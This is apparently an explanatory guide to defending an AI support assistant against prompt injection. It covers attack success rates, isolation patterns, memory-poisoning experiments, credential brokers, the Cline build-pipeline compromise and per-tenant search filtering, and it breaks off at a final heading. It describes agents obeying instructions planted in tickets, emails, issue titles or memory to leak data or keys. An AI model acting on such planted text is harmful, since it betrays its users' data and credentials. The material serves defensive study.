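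TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool results, which matter more to a helpdesk, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. These percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

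VentureBeat compared the laboratories' safety documents in 2026 and found no published prompt injection figures for Google's Gemini 3 models. A team that picks a model partly for its resistance to injection would have to run its own tests on Gemini.

Gray Swan also held a public contest with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Although only about 3% of attempts succeeded, $40,000 in prizes was enough to produce thousands of working attacks.

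The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on how much data one success exposes. At 0.2% per attempt, 1,000 hostile tickets would produce about two successes on average. In the helpdesk's first design, either could expose the records of all 1,000 tenants. If each ticket could reach only its sender's account, the company would lose almost nothing.

### Detectors as one layer

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's figures support this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time with the model alone and in none of 129 test scenarios with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode scans incoming material for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they happen,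 so an attacker has to get past the model and both checks.

Prompt-injection detectors raise false alarms. Suppose the helpdesk receives 1,000 tickets a day, one of them hostile, and installs a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine tickets. It will hold about ten genuine tickets for each hostile one, and the staff who review them will soon expect every alert to be false. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. A detector in front of the helpdesk assistant is worth having if flagged tickets go to a person and a missed attack can't reach anything valuable.

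### Fixing the plan before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. This rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The paper describes six patterns that follow it by restricting what an agent can do. Three of them are the main replacements for a context that mixes untrusted text with private records.

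In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model uses a trusted request to write a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything else, and code then runs only those calls. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, which read the calendar and email John Doe. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

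An attacker can therefore still control anything the plan leaves open. If the plan reads private records and emails a fixed recipient, planted text could put the wrong records in the message, which is harmless only if that recipient is allowed to see them. The agent also can't adapt the plan as it works, so if its first search finds nothing, it can't try a tool that the plan didn't include. The pattern also doesn't protect against malicious instructions in the request itself.

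In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes results between them. It may limit the quarantined model to tightly restricted answers, such as yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. Or it may store the quarantined model's text under a name and give the privileged model only the name.

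Suppose the quarantined model has to find an email address in a document. The orchestrator stores the answer, and the privileged model requests a message to the stored address without seeing it. The orchestrator fills in the address when it makes the call. An instruction in the document never reaches the privileged model, but the document can still supply the wrong address, so code has to check the stored value before using it. The pattern also prevents the privileged model from making decisions based on text it hasn't read.

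In **CaMeL**, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the privileged model writes a short program for the whole task. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to models without tools. This is more flexible than a list of calls because a program can contain conditions and loops. The interpreter that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks those origins against security rules before a tool runs. It could block an attempt to send account records to an address taken from a stranger's document, which the plain two-model pattern would allow unless somebody had written that check by hand.

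An attacker can still change content within the permitted flow. In the schedule example, a planted passage can alter the text that John Doe receives. Developers also have to write the security rules and update them as tools change. Tasks whose next step depends on what a document says are the hardest to fit into a program written beforehand. Rahman and Kim, who built only the planner/reader core of CaMeL for their test, note that CaMeL's developers report much larger losses of usefulness on such tasks than the 10% in *The Framing Gap*.

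### The helpdesk with a reader and a planner

None of the three patterns fits the helpdesk as it stands. They assume a trusted request and an untrusted document, but the ticket is both. A planner that may not read the ticket has nothing to plan from. A short form with fixed fields can carry the request across instead:

1. Code identifies the customer's account from the sender's verified address, and ignores any account named in the text of the ticket.
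2. The reader, a model with no tools and no access to records, reads the ticket and its attachments. It fills in the form by choosing one of 12 problem categories and one of 20 products, and by copying an invoice number if there is one.
3. Code rejects any value that isn't on the lists, and any invoice number that doesn't belong to the sender's account.
4. The planner, a separate model, sees the form but not the ticket, and chooses which records and manuals it needs.
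5. Code carries out the lookups for that one account.
6. The planner drafts a reply, and code sends it to the address on file.

For an account with five invoices, the invoice field has six possible values, including blank. Even an attacker who controls the reader completely can therefore make it produce only 12 × 20 × 6 = 1,440 different forms, each a question the customer could have asked about their own account. A reviewer could run every form and read the replies, which was impossible in the first design because the attacker could enter any text.

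In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, the reader handles untrustworthy input but has no private data or way to communicate, while the planner has both but doesn't read untrustworthy input. Only the form connects them. A free-text field in the form, such as a summary of the problem, would be as untrustworthy as the ticket, and the planner would read it alongside the account records. Developers will be tempted to add one anyway because it would improve replies.

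Staff can still use the reader's summary. The orchestrator can copy it into an internal note as plain text, with any links and images removed, without showing it to the planner.

Untrusted text can also reach the planner through the records, in company names and contract clauses that customers wrote. Where possible, the planner should receive dates, amounts and categories rather than whole records. When it needs free text, the lookup limit reduces the harm, because a customer who plants text in their own records can mostly reach only their own data. Text that several parties can edit, such as a contract with a third company, is an exception and needs a separate reader.

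The redesign makes the assistant less useful. If a ticket says that a customer was charged twice after a member of staff promised a refund by phone, the form records a billing problem and an invoice number but not the promise, and the reply may look as though nobody read the complaint. A thirteenth category, "other", would send such tickets to a person. The team can estimate how many tickets will need a person by having the reader fill in forms for a few hundred old ones. If 30% of 1,000 daily tickets do, staff will answer 300 a day by hand. The extra model call also adds some delay and expense to every ticket.

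### Stored memory as a delayed mixing point

Even if a design keeps the ticket and the records apart in every session, saved text can still bring them together later. The memory attack by Zhang and colleagues exploits this weakness. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data attackers can steal through a planted memory and how much the defences reduce usefulness.

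Das and colleagues tested attacks on an email assistant that reads and sends messages and remembers past conversations. The attacker sends one email, and when the assistant reads it, the planted text is stored in memory with no visible effect. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject, such as their income or health, the stored text causes the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the outgoing email contained all the personal details. The researchers used an automated search to refine the attacks on one set of cases and measured success on others.

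The stored text survived 100 ordinary sessions. With no defence, attacks then succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. Memory makes the attack stronger in one respect, because the application usually loads it into the system prompt, the part of the context that models trust most. Defences that look for instructions in tool results therefore miss it.

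Das and colleagues tested four defences applied to the memory itself. They scored usefulness on seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact or answering an email using stored information. The harmonic mean falls to zero if the assistant fails completely at any one kind of task, a failure that an ordinary average can hide. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that cuts past conversations into passages and searches them, much as the helpdesk's index does.

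| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness | Harmonic mean of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted text | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit each saved item to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending after loading tainted memory or reading the inbox | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The 80-character limit is the weakest of the four, because the search can find attacks short enough to fit. Blocking outgoing messages is the strongest, and its zero attack success rate comes from the design rather than from the model's behaviour. Das and colleagues proved this for their two-session attack, assuming that the taint label follows the text wherever it goes. If the agent rewrote a tainted passage and saved it as clean, the proof would no longer apply. The success rates are also uncertain. When Das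 and colleagues shuffled the order of the harmless sessions, results for this kind of memory had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

The two defences that score zero in the last column block any task that needs the action they forbid. An assistant that can't send after reading the inbox can't answer an email. The helpdesk assistant couldn't work at all under that rule, because it reads a ticket and sends a reply in every session. Saving only the user's messages keeps the assistant more useful, but it works because the email assistant's user is trustworthy and the incoming mail isn't. For the helpdesk, the user's messages are the tickets, so the rule would save the text that an attacker writes.

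Labelling each saved item with its source and keeping a separate store for each label suits the helpdesk better. The original tickets go into a store that only the reader can search. The planner's history of a customer consists of past forms, dates, amounts, and notes that staff have written or checked. If a customer returns after a month, the reply will take account of the earlier billing problem and its invoice, but not what the customer said about it. Tickets already in the shared index need to be labelled and separated in the same way before the new design goes into use.

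## Keeping API keys and passwords out of the model's reach

The planner in the redesigned helpdesk has to read a customer's invoice dates and amounts to write its reply, but it never has to read the key to the customer database. A key is a string of characters that proves to a service that the caller may use it, and ordinary code can add the key to a request after the model decides what to look up. Developers can therefore keep keys from the model without losing any feature, though they still have to weigh how many records to show it.

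A stolen key can also do more lasting harm than a stolen record, because the thief can use it repeatedly from their own computer, without any limits the application's code puts on lookups. Rahman and Kim's experiments showed that instructing the model never to reveal the key gives little protection.

Engineers call these strings API keys, passwords, credentials or secrets. They call some of them access tokens, which are unrelated to the word pieces, also called tokens, that models process.

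### How keys come within reach

The helpdesk's developers took the most direct route and put the database key in the system prompt. Tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and how to call it, are just as exposed because the model reads them too. A developer who copies a working request into a definition as an example also copies its key.

Agents that run commands can find keys that nobody put in a prompt. These agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. Programs there often read their keys from configuration files or from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent fooled by prompt injection can print the keys from either place. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent had 12 keys in a start-up file.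 On another agent's machine, every program could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials.

Desktop software has the same weakness. In *Threat Research*, a study by the identity company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) examined the settings files where Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code store details of their tool connections, often including keys in plain text. By default, any user of the computer could read them. Agents also save keys themselves. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a certain command, it saves the exact command, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

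Error messages and debugging output can also expose credentials, and they are easier to overlook. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new task. They drew 17,022 skills at random from one marketplace, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake keys, and found 520 that exposed credentials. That is 3.1% of the sample, or 6% of the 8,679 skills that contained any sign of credentials.

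In 437 of the 520 skills, the developer was careless rather than malicious. Printed output, mostly left over from debugging, caused 73.5% of the problems in those skills. In an ordinary program, a printed key appears on the developer's screen, but an agent framework adds printed text to the model's context so that the model can see how the program ran. An attacker can then use a planted instruction to get the key. Of the 437 skills, 237 behaved normally until Chen and colleagues had them read material containing planted instructions.

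Customers paste keys into support conversations even when nobody asks for them. In August 2025, attackers stole the text of support cases from Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no sign of misuse and replaced them all (Cloudflare, 2025). If a company indexes such cases for an assistant to search, retrieval could put one customer's token into the model's context while it handles another customer's ticket.

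### One key in five stages

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure of a key into five stages. The helpdesk's database key goes through them as follows:

1. **Introduction.** A developer pastes the key into the system prompt.
2. **Propagation.** The application copies the prompt into every model request and every trace. At 1,000 tickets a day, a logging vendor that keeps traces for 90 days would hold 90,000 copies.
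3. **Trigger.** A hostile ticket gets the model to disclose the key or use it for the attacker. An ordinary mistake by the model could also put the key in a reply.
4. **Execution.** The attacker uses the key to read the accounts of all 1,000 tenants and, if it also permits writing, to change or delete them.
5. **Persistence.** The key keeps working from the attacker's own computer after the ticket closes, until somebody revokes it.

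Injection detectors and models trained to resist injection act at the third stage, when thousands of copies of the key may already exist. Removing the key from everything the model can read eliminates the first two stages, whatever the model does. Kenney and colleagues caution that this doesn't deal with the fourth stage, because an agent without a key can still request a harmful operation over a connection it is allowed to use.

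### The Cline case

Build systems, the automated jobs that test and release software, hold valuable keys, and some now run agents that read bug reports from the public. Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users, added such a job on December 21, 2025. According to its founder's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job gave Claude the text of every issue opened on Cline's public GitHub page, along with a tool for running shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue.

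The developers had let the job read Cline's code and write on issues, but not change the code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the only secret directly exposed to the agent was the key for calling Claude. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a different job, which built a test version every night.

Both jobs could use the same GitHub cache, which stores files so that builds don't have to download them again. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Separating test versions from main versions didn't help, because the registries that distribute Cline accept the same tokens for both.

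Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instructions in the issue title every time. The same model had resisted nearly all single attacks in Gray Swan's test. One likely reason for the difference is that Cline's job pasted the title into the developers' instructions, where it had the same standing as the rest of the prompt.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, followed up three times without a useful answer, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes, but an attacker had already exploited the flaw. Michael Bargury, who demonstrated the hostile calendar invitation at Black Hat, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found an issue from January 28 that used Khan's technique in its title (Bargury, 2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*). Khan had tested the technique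 on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the idea there.

Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens and deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. Cline's staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them. On February 17, someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. It was the current version for about eight hours.

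OpenClaw is legitimate software, so Rizwan rates the harm as low. Bargury also thinks the evidence fits a researcher's demonstration, though he objects to the low severity rating. The same token would have let its holder publish malware.

The publishing tokens were never in the agent's context or sandbox. The path to them ran through a location that the agent could write to and a more privileged job later read, so a reviewer who listed only what the agent could read would have missed it. Reviewers need to check who can write to caches, shared folders and build files, and what later reads them, just as they would for an agent's memory.

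Cline has removed the triage agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that publish, and stopped storing an npm token. For each release, GitHub issues a short-lived proof of the publishing job's identity, which npm accepts in place of a stored token. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that maintainers who adopt this method must also disable publishing with traditional tokens, since an old token would otherwise still work.

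Other agents have had problems like Cline's. According to SecurityWeek, researchers used text in pull-request titles and comments to make agents from Anthropic and Google that run in GitHub's build system reveal credentials. Anthropic's agent, which reviews code for security problems, could be made to publish the credentials as a security finding.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a component outside the model that adds the key to an approved request, so that the model never holds it. A request passes through it in five steps:

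1. The application gives the model a list of connectors, with names such as "customer accounts" and no keys.
2. The model names a connector and fills in the details of its request, such as which invoice it wants.
3. Code checks the request against fixed rules, including whether this session may use the connector and whether the operation is on the permitted list.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request to the one host recorded for that connector. The model can't supply a different host.
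5. The broker returns the result, after removing any trace of the key from error messages.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes keeping keys away from agents in its build system, where by default every process on the machine can see them. GitHub put the agent in its own container, a sealed-off part of the machine, and moved the keys for the model and outside tools into separate containers that forward the agent's requests. This made the agent less useful at first, because coding work needs compilers, scripts and other files from the machine. GitHub then let the agent read the machine's files but covered selected folders with empty ones.

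Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. On September 27, 2026, they ran code in the sandbox where an agent's code would run and tried to find the key or get the broker to send it to the wrong place. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

One of the two experiments used a connector for GitHub. The code requested details of the logged-in account without supplying a key, and GitHub returned them, which showed that the broker was adding a working key somewhere. The code then looked for that key in its own outgoing request, in its environment variables, and in the responses from echo services, which are websites that send back whatever they receive. It found no key in any of them. A request to OpenAI, which the connector didn't cover, failed because it carried no credentials.

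The other experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code searched 12 places where key files are usually stored and tried two addresses from which programs on cloud machines can often get credentials. It found nothing, and all 16 probes in the two experiments had the expected outcome.

The FRED connector didn't work. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector was set to send it in a header, a separate part of the request, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues recorded this separately from the security results because nothing had leaked. The failure is still a practical risk, because a developer who hits this error close to a deadline may paste the key into the code to get the lookup working, which puts it back within the model's reach.

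Sixteen probes chosen by the product's makers are a small test, and none was a prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a permitted server redirects the request to another address, or when an attacker controls a permitted server. Still, the results are good evidence that code searching the usual places couldn't find the key.

A broker also gathers many keys in one place, which makes it a more valuable target than any single key it holds. In 2024, as Kenney and colleagues recount, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the keys its users had stored for their applications and advised them to replace their credentials. A broker should therefore run on its own, with no model and no need to read documents.

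### Misusing a connection without the key

GitHub's design gives agents "zero access to secrets", but researchers at the security company Noma still got private data out of it. Levi reports in *GitLost* that they posted an issue in a public repository, and the agent fetched data from the same organisation's private repositories. The attacker needed no key because the agent could already read those repositories. Security engineers call a program with broad rights a confused deputy when someone who lacks those rights tricks it into using them.

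Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker. They multiplied each threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25.

| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the agent's sandbox | 20 | 4 |
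| Connector with too many rights | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Key leaked through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The over-privileged connector and indirect injection have the highest remaining scores, and Kenney and colleagues describe them as the threats that "move least". That is true of the connector, whose score drops by only a quarter, from 20 to 15, because a valid key with the right to delete records keeps that right wherever the company stores it. But the score for injection roughly halves, from 25 to 12, while misconfiguration falls by just three points. All the scores are judgements by people who sell the product, not measurements, and the drop for injection most needs testing. Kenney and colleagues agree, and call running a standard set of injection attacks against a broker the most valuable next step.

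Three properties of a key determine how much a fooled model can do through a broker: its scope (the operations it permits), its lifetime (how long it works), and whether it is limited to what one user may see. Each protects against something different, as the helpdesk example shows.

| Key for the customer database | What a thief with a copy could do | What a fooled model could do through the broker |
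|---|---|---|
| Full rights, no expiry, all tenants | Read and change every account until somebody revokes it | Read and change every account |
| Read-only scope | Read every account until somebody revokes it | Read every account |
| 15-minute lifetime | Read and change every account for up to 15 minutes | Read and change every account in any session |
| Limited to one customer | Read and change that customer's account until somebody revokes it | Read and change that customer's account |
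| All three limits | Read one account for up to 15 minutes | Read one account |

Giving a key a short lifetime doesn't stop a tricked model from misusing it while it is valid. Short lifetimes also protect less against theft than they used to. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November, in which an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked key and began copying data from the victim's cloud vault within five minutes. A key that expired after 15 minutes would have lasted long enough for this. Some systems therefore also tie a token to the program that requested it, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

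Per-user keys help most in the helpdesk, where each user is a customer with a single account. They help less when an assistant works for a senior employee. In the remote tool servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, an agent received every right of the person who authorised it, so a manager's agent may be able to read most of the company's files.

Anthropic doesn't rely on narrowly scoped keys alone for the agents it hosts. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that narrow scoping assumes there are things a model can't do with a limited token, and that models keep getting more capable. An early version kept the credentials in the same container where it ran Claude's generated code, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to get them. Anthropic moved the credentials into a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy now fetches them for each session.

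*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines a broker with narrow, short-lived tokens tied to a user. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues the second agent a token with the same rights or fewer, and code can't widen those rights later. The broker is about 160 lines of Python and never calls a model. In the paper's tests, it blocked four attacks that succeeded in the default setup: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra rights and a compromised helper agent. The paper records each attack only as blocked or successful, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how it would hold up against attackers who adapt to it.

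### The helpdesk's keys

The helpdesk assistant depends on five keys, and none of them needs to enter a model's context.

| Key | Who holds it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | The broker | Reading one account, for two minutes |
| Search index | The broker | Searching, without adding or deleting passages |
| Email | The code that sends replies | Sending mail from the support address |
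| Model provider | A proxy between the application and the provider | Calling the model, up to a daily spending limit |
| Logging vendor | The code that writes traces | Adding traces, without reading old ones |

When a ticket arrives, code identifies the sender's account as before, and the broker obtains a token that can read only that account. The planner can request "invoices" or "subscription details" but not another customer's data, because the request has no field for an account. If a lookup fails, the planner receives a short fixed message, and the full error goes to a log that no model reads.

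The earlier redesign relied on the lookup code to stay within one account. Now the database also blocks access to any other account, so a bug in that code can't expose another tenant's data. The broker still needs a credential that can issue tokens for all 1,000 tenants, and that credential is the most valuable secret in the system.

The database must be able to restrict a token to one account, which may mean adding access rules to every table. Each ticket needs an extra request, and the assistant stops working if the broker does. Fixed error messages also make faults harder to diagnose. The assistant can no longer compare customers, for instance to notice that ten of them reported the same outage that morning. Staff would need a separate report for that, with names and ticket text removed.

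### Finding keys before indexing

The helpdesk's 2 million indexed passages include old tickets, some of which will contain keys that customers pasted. The scan should run on each whole document before the application splits it into passages, because a split in the middle of a key could hide the key from the scanner.

Cloudflare combined several methods to search its stolen cases. Pattern matching finds keys with a known format, such as a prefix that a provider gives all its keys. Entropy measures find strings that look random, such as long runs of mixed letters and digits. Neither method is good at finding passwords that people make up. Apiiro found that two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly missed passwords typed in ordinary commands, because a password there looks like any other word. Scanning for nearby words such as "password" or "login" would catch some of these but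 raise more false alarms.

If the scanner flags 0.5% of the passages, staff would have 10,000 to check, which would take about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. Replacing every flagged string with a marker such as "removed: possible key" is more practical. The marker will sometimes replace a serial number or an order reference, so the assistant will answer a few questions badly. The company can reduce these errors by exempting its own reference formats.

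Removing a key from the index doesn't make it safe, because copies remain in the original ticket, the customer's sent mail and any backups. If the key is for the helpdesk company's own product, the company can revoke it and issue another. Otherwise it can only urge the customer to replace the key, as Cloudflare did for any credentials customers had shared in a support case.

### What to rotate after exposure

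Rotating a key means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. A company should do this whenever a key has entered a model's context, a trace, a ticket or a public repository, without waiting for evidence of theft. The evidence may never appear. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on November 10 in which an attacker stole keys from more than 1,800 repositories and usually deleted the logs of the malicious job. Responding to an exposure involves more than the key itself:

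- **The exposed key.** After revoking it, staff should try to use it and confirm that the service refuses. Cline adopted this test after its management page misled it.
- **Every key within the same reach.** If an attacker ran code in a sandbox or build job, the company should replace every secret that the code could have read. It should include jobs that share a cache or folder with the first one.
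- **Access that the attacker created.** In the November campaign, the malware made new long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud, changed a rule so that any Amazon account could take on the victim's role, and added new ways to sign in to Microsoft's. Replacing the stolen keys leaves the last two in place, so staff have to find and remove them in each cloud account.

Deleting a key from a file is not enough to keep it out of the model's reach. In a test by the security company GitGuardian, an AI agent recovered a key from the version history, even though the developer had removed it in the change right after adding it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had deleted from their own skills remained in more than 50 independent copies.

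A broker makes rotation easier because staff replace the key in one place, without changing any prompt or tool definition. The helpdesk's developers still have to revoke the database key from the first design before they switch to the new one. Otherwise the old key will keep working for anyone who finds it in an old trace.

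## Limiting document search to the right customer before results are chosen

The helpdesk's broker now limits the customer-database key to one account, but the search-index key still gives access to all 2 million passages. A search can therefore return text from any of the 1,000 tenants, even when the ticket contains no attack.

Most such searches use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The application turns the question into a vector too, and the index returns the passages with the nearest vectors, regardless of who owns them. If two tenants have both complained about a duplicate invoice, a question from one about duplicate invoices will rank the other's complaint high too. Keyword search has the same problem, because it ranks passages by the words they contain.

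OWASP lists this mixing of customers' documents under vector and embedding weaknesses. Arceo and Narsing (2026) state in *Securing the Agent* that a search should return a passage only if it is relevant enough to the question and the access policy permits the user to read it. The index handles relevance. Developers can check permission in the prompt, after the model answers, between the search and the model, during the search, or by giving each tenant its own index.

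### Checking in the prompt or after the answer

A developer can filter in the prompt by labeling each passage with its owner and telling the model to use only the current customer's passages. The full text of other customers' passages is then in both the context and the trace. Only an instruction protects those passages, and Rahman and Kim's reworded pages often defeated instructions of that kind.

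Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat measured how often an unrestricted search returns another tenant's text. They created three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each on partly overlapping subjects. In 300 queries per configuration, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage the user had no right to read, and with the check, none did. They tested only the search, and a model might have kept some of the text out of its answer.

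They also ran 90 queries worded as prompt injections. The unrestricted search returned other tenants' text for 62% to 80% of these, and the restricted search returned it for none. The injection wording gave the attacker no advantage over a plain question, because the search ranks text by similarity and has no instructions to override.

Using a model to judge permission is no better than using a simple rule. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, describes an AI filter that guessed whether a user's role allowed a request. It was right for 85% of 389 queries, but a fixed filter scored slightly higher on a combined measure of missed and false matches. The survey also cites a test in which access rules inside the database cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries. A better reason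 to trust database rules is that they compare the owner's ID with the user's ID and involve no guessing.

Scanning the finished reply for other customers' data may come too late, because the model has already read that data and may have put it into a tool request. A scan for customers' names would also miss a paraphrase that leaves the names out. If the application blocks replies only when a matching document exists, a customer learns from the refusal that the document exists.

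### Checking between the search and the model

The helpdesk's first design searched all 2 million passages, then used code to discard other tenants' results. This keeps their text away from the model as long as the code has no bugs, and it is fast. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the permission check added about 19 milliseconds, including 14 to confirm the user's identity, while the model took several seconds to answer.

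The usual problem with filtering by customer after the search is that too few results remain. The average customer owns 2,000 of the 2 million passages, or 0.1%. Suppose for now that each candidate has a 0.1% chance of belonging to the customer who asked, whatever the question. The top 50 candidates will then include 0.05 of that customer's passages on average, and the chance that they include at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.

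| Candidates fetched | Customer's own passages, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.015 | 1.5% | almost 0% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% | 97% |

If a developer wants five passages and fetches 5,000 candidates, an average of five will belong to the right customer, but 44% of searches will find fewer than five. Fetching 10,000 makes a shortage rare, but the application must check them all and throw away about 9,990 for every ticket.

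*Pre-filtering vector index by tenant property in multi-tenant setup*, a developer's post on the forum of the database company Neo4j, describes a live product that fetched the 50 nearest passages across all customers, kept those belonging to the customer that asked, and returned the best five. As large customers added data, small ones began to get no results even though they had matching documents. To those customers, the assistant seems not to know about their contract, and someone in a hurry may try to fix this by loosening the filter that keeps customers' data separate.

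Arceo and Narsing measured the same effect using recall@5, the share of a user's five best permitted passages that the search returns. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed, filtered them, and repeated the test with larger and larger collections.

| Passages in the collection | Recall@5 when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
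| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No tenant saw another tenant's text at any collection size. The scores match what a tenant would get if it kept about 20 passages while the other tenants added more. In a collection of 1,000 passages, that tenant would own 2%, so 25 candidates would include half of one of its passages on average, a tenth of the five it needs. This suggests that recall depends more on the tenant's share of the collection than on the collection's size. With 25 candidates, an average helpdesk tenant would get a Recall@5 of about 0.005.

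### How real similarity changes the numbers

The customer's share of the passages nearest a question depends on what the question is about. If a ticket mentions the customer's own project names, 10% or more of the nearest passages may belong to that customer. If it asks how to reset a password, hundreds of customers have nearly identical passages, so the share may be 0.1% or less.

*Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates* (Das, Devadkar and Godbole, 2026) defines local density as the share of nearby passages that a user may read. It models filtering after the search as a series of independent draws, as in the table of candidates. In tests with evenly spread permitted items, the model predicted recall to within 0.2 percentage points on average across 35 settings. As a rule of thumb, recovering about 95% of the ten best results requires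 fetching 1.25 × 10 ÷ local density candidates, or 12,500 at a local density of 0.1%.

The prediction failed when the permitted items were clustered. Putting a tenant's average local density into the formula overestimated recall in all 15 clustered settings, by as much as 26 points, because the average hides the queries with very low density. Suppose a customer's own passages make up 1% of the passages near half of its tickets and 0.02% of those near the other half. The average of 0.51% suggests that 1,000 candidates will include about five of the customer's passages. Tickets in the first half would actually get about ten each, while those in the second half would average 0.2, and four out of five of them would get none.

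Das, Devadkar and Godbole therefore advise basing the number of candidates on the low end of the range of local densities. Their test vectors came from standard image collections, so the error may differ for support tickets. A helpdesk team could measure its own error by counting, for each of a few hundred old tickets, how many of the nearest 1,000 passages belong to the sender.

### When filtering after the search is reasonable

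The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source system for storing and checking permissions, describes filtering after the search as the most common approach, provided that permissions are checked before the model reads any of the results. The application sends the candidate documents to OpenFGA in one batch and adds only the permitted ones to the model's context. The documentation recommends fetching two or three times as many candidates as needed.

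That advice works when users can read most of what they search. If an employee can open 80% of a company's internal documents, 15 candidates will include about 12 readable ones. It fails for the helpdesk, where 15 candidates would include one of the customer's own passages on 1.5% of searches. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* makes the same distinction and recommends other methods for users who can read only a small percentage of a large collection. For software with many tenants, it suggests putting the tenant filter in the search query itself. It calls duplicating the permission rules this way "not ideal", since developers have to keep them consistent in two places, but a reasonable trade-off.

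### What filtered results can still reveal

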